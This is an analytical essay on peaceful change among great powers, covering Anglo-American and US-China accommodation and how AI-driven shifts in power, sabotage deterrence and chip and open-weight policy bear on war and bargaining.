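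China is the largest case. Paul argues that without the American opening of the 1970s, China would have stayed poor and isolated, and its leaders could not have adopted a policy of peaceful rise. This seems right, but economic accommodation, unlike a council seat, makes the recipient stronger. In Fearon's terms, it may secure peace now but increase what the rising state can demand later. Paul concedes that nobody knows what will happen if China's demands exceed what the United States will accept. He defends accommodation by pointing to the alternative, an impoverished and resentful China that backs insurgencies abroad, as it did under Mao.

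### Reforming international organisations

International organisations could in principle adjust privileges routinely, which Article 19 of the League Covenant did not do. Paul and colleagues look for change within organisations, among them, and in the balance between the powers that use them. They draw on a Handbook chapter by Frédéric Mérand and Vincent Pouliot, who find that institutions can restrain violence and build trust but can also entrench the status quo and exclude states.

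The IMF shows both effects. Its members vote roughly in proportion to their financial quotas, and reforms have shifted some quota share to China and other emerging economies, but the United States has kept enough votes to block major decisions by itself. China has also set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. States often prefer founding a new organisation to reforming an old one, and of 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2005, 218 have since ceased to exist. Founding a rival bank is a fairly harmless way for a rising power to pursue its ambitions, as long as the bank does not become a tool of military competition.

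Success can also undermine an organisation. In the 2025 volume, Aseema Sinha argues that the World Trade Organization let emerging powers rise peacefully in the 1990s and 2000s, which later produced a backlash among people in the West who had lost out. Christopher Layne, the volume's realist critic, thinks the existing organisations depend on American power and so are unlikely to manage its decline. The Security Council is evidence for his view, because the same five countries have held its permanent seats since 1945 and each can veto a Charter amendment that would add a sixth.

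### Britain and the United States

The standard example of successful accommodation is Britain's acceptance of American power around 1900. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration, claiming that the United States had a right to a say. Britain at first refused but later agreed. The tribunal gave most of the disputed land to British Guiana, so Britain's real concession was accepting the American claim to primacy in the region. In 1901 Britain released the United States from an 1850 treaty that had barred either country from controlling a Central American canal alone. Two years later, the British judge on a joint tribunal sided with the Americans over the border between Alaska and Canada, which infuriated Canadians. Britain also reduced its fleet in American waters.

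Britain gained the benefit Gilpin described, because it no longer had to plan for a war across the Atlantic and could concentrate on Germany. Paul thinks this kind of accommodation needed a common enemy or potential rival. The United States had a similar reason to accommodate China in the 1970s, when both feared the Soviet Union.

The peaceful transition from British to American dominance is nearly unique. In *Safe Passage*, Schake (2017) follows nine crises between the two countries from 1823 to the Second World War. Schake had planned to compare five peaceful transitions between a dominant and a rising power, but found only this one. Michael Green compares it with the rise of Germany and Japan, where both deterrence and accommodation failed, and counts one success in three cases.

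Scholars also dispute whether Britain accommodated the United States at all. Paul reports that Ali Zeren and John Hall, in his 2016 volume, argue that the Americans pushed their way into the British order. The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 supports their argument. An article in War on the Rocks quotes the judgement that the conference worked because the United States threatened an arms race that would bankrupt Britain. The Americans also forced Britain to end the alliance with Japan that Britain relied on to protect its interests in Asia.

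Carr would not have seen a contradiction, since he thought that most peaceful change happens under pressure. But if a state has been accommodated when it is content with its share, the concessions of 1895–1903 did not accommodate the United States, which made further demands in 1921. Britain could keep conceding because none of the demands threatened its survival. The British also saw the Americans as people much like themselves. According to the review in Providence (2019), Schake concludes that China's ideology cannot appeal to Americans in this way, and that a transition without such an affinity will require force. But Britain and the United States also had a shared rival and an ocean between them, and a single case cannot show whether affinity or one of these other conditions was necessary.

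### Three transitions and three scenarios

He and colleagues, including Paul, apply these ideas to the United States and China. They adapt Gilpin's kinds of change into three transitions. Systemic transitions (a new distribution of power among the great powers) and systems transitions (new political units and principles) largely match Gilpin's categories of the same names. They date the systems transition to sovereign states to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. They add institutional transitions, which change the main rules and organisations, as when the United Nations replaced the League of Nations. Only major changes count as institutional transitions. New voting shares at the IMF would not qualify, but a Chinese-led IMF that lent without conditions would.

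The United Nations came out of the Second World War and the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, so both examples count against optimism about peaceful change. Paul and his colleagues accept that earlier orders usually changed through war. They expect the rivalry to change institutions and the distribution of power, but think a systems transition is remote, though AI might one day cause one by moving power from states to companies. They then describe three ways in which change could be peaceful, each of which could go wrong.

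| Scenario | Who manages the order | When it is most likely | What it could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful coexistence (minimalist) | Each state runs its own affairs and respects the others' sovereignty | The United States and China remain the two leading powers | Hegemonic war, or wars by proxy and against weaker states |
| Adaptable concerts (in between) | Great and regional powers, in groups that vary with the problem | Power spreads to India, Brazil and others | Flexible oligarchy, in which the strong rule for their own benefit |
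| Inclusive governance (maximalist) | States together with companies, experts and citizens' groups | Common dangers threaten the survival of states | Selective sovereignty, in which strong states and firms govern inside weaker countries |

Paul and his colleagues consider peaceful coexistence the most realistic option, partly because it needs hardly any new institutions. They trace it to the five principles of a 1954 agreement between China and India, which included non-aggression and respect for each other's territory. The two countries fought a border war in 1962, so agreeing on the principles is not enough to keep the peace.

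They expect no major war between the United States and China, mainly because of nuclear deterrence. They add that current military technology favours defence, so neither government can expect the quick victory that European leaders imagined in 1914. Like Kenneth Waltz, they think two leading powers balance each other more stably than several would. Both governments already compete mainly through tariffs, export controls and rival institutions. Within international institutions, the United States has lately been the more revisionist of the two. Under President Trump it has left the World Health Organization and started a tariff war, while China has often defended existing bodies. Most other countries have declined to side with either power, which makes the rigid alliances of earlier eras harder to form.

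Paul and his colleagues allow for a large war over Taiwan, or a regional war involving both powers, but predict that such a conflict would probably not grow into a hegemonic war. They admit that the separation of the two economies is weakening one restraint, and that plans for limited nuclear strikes could weaken another.

### Whether peaceful change is worth having

Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman (2018), in *Is Peaceful Change in World Politics Always Desirable?*, dispute the assumption that scholars should encourage peaceful change. They define it narrowly, as a leading state voluntarily ceding its dominant role in one or more regions to a challenger. They expect a declining state to accept this only if it is confident that it lacks the means to resist, if resistance would require too much sacrifice at home, or if domestic constraints prevent its leaders from resisting. None of these conditions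 depends on whether the challenger would run the region well. A state may give way because it is exhausted, and the region's inhabitants then have to live with the result. Paul and his colleagues partly concede the point when they write that peaceful change can have "violent or unsavory outcomes". Such a transfer would fail their maximalist standard, but that standard does not settle whether a government should fight to prevent it.

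Accommodation can also reward threats, as critics of appeasement said in the 1930s. Paul thinks North Korea pursued nuclear weapons to ensure the regime's survival, and that this worked, since hardly anyone now treats war with North Korea as feasible. He acknowledges that this has shown other states that they can get away with acquiring nuclear weapons if they push hard enough. India, his example of successful accommodation, raises a milder form of the same problem, because it obtained its agreement after testing nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Refusing all concessions would not remove the problem, since a state that expects nothing from negotiation has a strong reason to arm. Concessions made before any threat would show states that they can gain without making one, but Gilpin and Carr both explained why leaders seldom make such concessions.

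Deterrence may also explain some of the peace that Paul and his colleagues credit to accommodation. Nuclear weapons and strong defences come first among the reasons for expecting no major war over China's rise, and neither requires concessions. Paul replies that deterrence delays conflict without settling the dispute, and that it can provoke an attack, as American pressure on Japan did in 1941.

As with the Soviet retreat, deterrence explains the absence of war better than it explains the change. It can explain why the United States and China have not fought, but not why China gained its seat at the United Nations or its votes in the IMF. Even the Anglo-American case, which predates nuclear weapons, is mixed, because Britain knew it could hardly defend Canada against an American army. The difference matters most today in Taiwan. China wants the island itself, so recognition elsewhere is a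 poor substitute, and conceding Taiwan would mean deciding the future of more than twenty million people without their consent, as the powers did with Czechoslovakia at Munich. Accommodation can do little there, and peace depends mainly on deterrence.

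## Shifts in power caused by AI, and whether peaceful change can manage them

The shifts in power that Gilpin and Paul studied mostly took decades. According to He and colleagues, AI could cause a deeper change, a systems transition, by moving power from states to companies. If the firms that own advanced AI also come to dominate surveillance, decision-making and even coercion, sovereignty may stop being the organising principle of world politics. Governments will also use AI to strengthen themselves, so He and colleagues expect many competing players, as with the internet. They accept that one power could change this by monopolising a foolproof offensive weapon, but think this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly.

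He and colleagues also warn that AI's role in international relations "may be overstated", citing two press articles from August 2024, one of which reported a hedge fund's view that AI was overhyped. That view of the technology is now out of date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic, even odds of completing a task that takes a person about twelve hours, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. This progress does not settle whether AI will change the ranking of states, so the caution of He and colleagues on that question still has some force.

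*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint posted with the American Political Science Association, tries to connect AI to the ranking of states by power. Power transition theory, which A.F.K. Organski set out in 1958, holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state. It traces a state's power to its population, its economy and the capacity of its political system. The preprint argues that AI acts on these inputs, so scholars should treat it as a change in the sources of power rather than another weapon. For example, a country with a shrinking workforce, such as China, would lose less power if AI could do the missing workers' jobs. However, the argument is conceptual and does not settle how fast the inputs will change, which is what matters most in Fearon's account of war.

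### Slow adoption or a sudden lead

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects AI to shift power slowly. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he disputes the idea, which Gilpin shared, that states rise by dominating the newest industries. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because Americans spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries and trained large numbers of engineers to use them. Japan later led in parts of electronics without overtaking the United States, which adopted computers more widely.

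On this account, AI will shift power over decades towards whichever country uses it most widely. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China. Araya and He (2024), in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI*, thought China might instead dominate the industrial use of AI, although the United States led in discovery. Either way, governments would have years to adjust votes, trade rules and alliances.

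The rival account is that whoever builds the strongest systems gains the advantage. If AI can do the research that improves AI, a small lead might grow until nobody can close it. Much depends on how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and so far they have copied quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best models on public sale with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in hacking ability, which has more direct military uses.

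These figures support He and colleagues on diffusion, with two qualifications. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be wider. Also, if progress speeds up, a gap of the same number of months means a larger difference in capability. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a model to predict text and score it by its loss. If the model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, so a lower average loss means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A developer that stayed four months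 behind would have trailed by 0.007 at the old pace and would trail by 0.052 at the new one.

The acceleration may not last. In a pseudonymous forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. The data fit this reading fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. But Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of further advances could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A government cannot tell in advance which forecast is right and may feel safer acting on the more alarming one.

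### Preventive attack

A sudden lead in AI would create an unusual form of the commitment problem. In Gilpin's theory, the challenger grows faster and the established power is tempted to strike first. With AI, the state pulling ahead might be the United States, which already leads the international order. China would then have a motive to act early, because it could not be sure that the United States would still keep its promises in a year or two. If Chinese developers took the lead, the United States would have that motive instead.

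Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a policy on this motive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI capable of dominating it. It would spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then openly attack its data centres and power supply, if necessary with missiles. Since each side can expect this, each should hold back from a bid for dominance. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the strategic situation. To make it more stable, they advise states to state the steps of escalation in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

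The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak, as three analysts at the RAND Corporation (Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr) objected soon after. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas in the AI version it threatens to strike first, against research that crosses a threshold nobody has defined. Sabotage may also only delay a project, since engineers can rebuild a data centre and keep copies of a model elsewhere. The attacker would then have to strike repeatedly, and each strike could start the war that the policy is meant to prevent.

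Low-cost sabotage creates another danger, because it could make bargaining fail over smaller shifts in power. In the earlier example of the commitment problem, war cost each side 10, and bargaining failed only if the declining state's chance of winning dropped from 70% to below 20% within a year. If an attack cost each side 1 and settled the contest just as surely, bargaining would fail if that chance dropped below 38%. Covert cyberattacks might have this effect, although they would rarely settle a contest so completely.

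Nuclear weapons still discourage open war, as they did in the Cold War. AI could undo that restraint only by threatening the arsenals, or appearing to. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns in particular about what AI appears to make possible. Aggressors have often started wars because they thought a new technology would bring quick victory, as Germany did with railways in 1914 and the United States did with precision weapons in Iraq in 2003. AI could encourage a similar hope of destroying an enemy's leadership before it can respond. He and colleagues are probably right that today's weapons favour defence, but leaders may misjudge this, as generals did in 1914.

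### Whether rivals can tell who is ahead

Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that mutual sabotage requires each side to know roughly how far the other's AI has advanced. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres but may miss a better training method, so a state might overlook a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. Ordinary bargaining has the same difficulty because states hide their strength, as Japan hid its plans from Russia in 1904.

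In November 2026 OpenAI published its loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as unsure of the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures showed competitors where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, with perplexity as a suggested measure.

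Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on loss because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, then jump ahead once the limit rose.

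Mowshowitz adds that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because each company divides text into fragments in its own way and trains on different data. He still wants every company to publish them, since even a trend within one company is informative. Rival states face a greater obstacle, because nobody outside the company that trained a model can measure its loss, whereas the naval powers that met in Washington in 1921 could count one another's battleships. Inspectors would need access to the model and to test data that the developer had not seen, and a government that allowed this would expose one of its most valuable secrets. Computing power is easier to observe but is a cruder measure, especially when better methods produce more capable models with the same chips.

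### Whether companies or states hold the power

All of these proposals came from companies, which seems to support He and colleagues' expectation that power will move to companies. The sources of AI funding also fit this expectation. According to CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, while private investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. Earlier technologies that mattered to American power, such as nuclear physics and the internet, relied on public money.

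But the US government has not lost its sovereignty to these companies, because it can still take their best products off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. A June executive order had promised a voluntary framework and said that it did not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the outcome as licensing in practice.

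The US government does not always want to use its power over AI companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six firms (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president told the gathering that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) adds that the White House was considering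 making the commitments binding.

So the United States has delegated much of the work while keeping the power to intervene. Most other countries have no such power over the companies whose models they use. For them, the June episode was a reminder that a decision in Washington can remove a service they depend on. This is a shift of power from some states to others, which the older theories can account for. A treaty also remains possible in principle, because the governments that would have to sign it can still give orders to the companies it would bind.

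### What states could concede

Carr expected the stronger side to make the larger sacrifices. By Fearon's argument, the side gaining power must give up something it cannot easily take back. Few of the concessions states might offer one another over AI meet both conditions.

**Chips and computing power.** Advanced chips are the most valuable concession the United States could make to China, and it has mostly refused. It began restricting exports of the best AI chips in October 2022 to hold China back. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The next month the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming denial. The policy is still to exclude China, with an exception for approved sales.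 Selling chips is a credible concession because they are hard to take back once delivered, but they also strengthen the buyer, and Washington can cut off the next shipment at any time. Exclusion, however, gives China reason to think it will get no share of the advantage by agreement, and so more reason to fear an American lead and to build its own chip industry.

**Shares of the gains.** A state that has grown much stronger could break its promise to share the future profits of AI. Releasing open weights is a more durable way to share the gains, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. Whatever the motive, that decision accommodates other countries to some extent. The concession is limited, though, because the best American open-weight model in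 early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading models on sale by Raschka's measure. The best Chinese one was only 93 days behind, so China is giving the world the more capable free model and gaining influence by doing so.

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Li complained that a few countries and companies might keep AI for themselves. The proposal accommodates developing countries by offering them a voice in rule-making and help with the technology. It works more like soft balancing towards the United States, because it would deny legitimacy to rules made in Washington. China would lead the new body, as it does the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

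The United Nations offers the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first dialogue planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Every member state can take part, so the dialogue accommodates states that have no frontier AI company. But it hardly restrains anyone, because it cannot issue binding rules and its mandate excludes military AI, the area in which a sudden lead would be most dangerous. At the Security Council in September 2025, the American representative rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Other states gain little from a forum that places so few constraints on the leading power.

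Mutual, verified limits on the pace of AI development would help with the commitment problem more directly than any gift, because they would slow the shift in power itself. They would restrain both sides, but the leading side would give up more, which is what Carr asked of the strong and why they may refuse. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not go that far because it is a plan for companies. If only American companies kept to it, Chinese developers would use the pause to catch up, and the US government might then see a safety measure as unilateral retreat.

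The American and Chinese governments have cooperated on AI before. He and colleagues cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which both signed and which recognised the risks of the most advanced models, as well as unofficial dialogues between think tanks and United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Araya and He note that China endorsed a 2023 call for responsible military use of AI but did not sign the American declaration on the same subject. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise is hard to verify, and it was easy to make because it requires neither side to give up anything it wants.

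He and colleagues hope that the two states will cooperate because uncontrolled AI could threaten the sovereignty of both. Araya and He draw similar hope from the Cold War, when the superpowers negotiated limits on missiles and biological weapons despite deep mistrust. But according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety despite* (2 October 2026), Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety although his summit with Xi had made progress. He also announced the voluntary accord with six American companies, according to the article's summary. Washington thus accepted promises of restraint from its own firms but declined to seek them from China, the one state whose restraint would make it safer for those firms to keep their promises.
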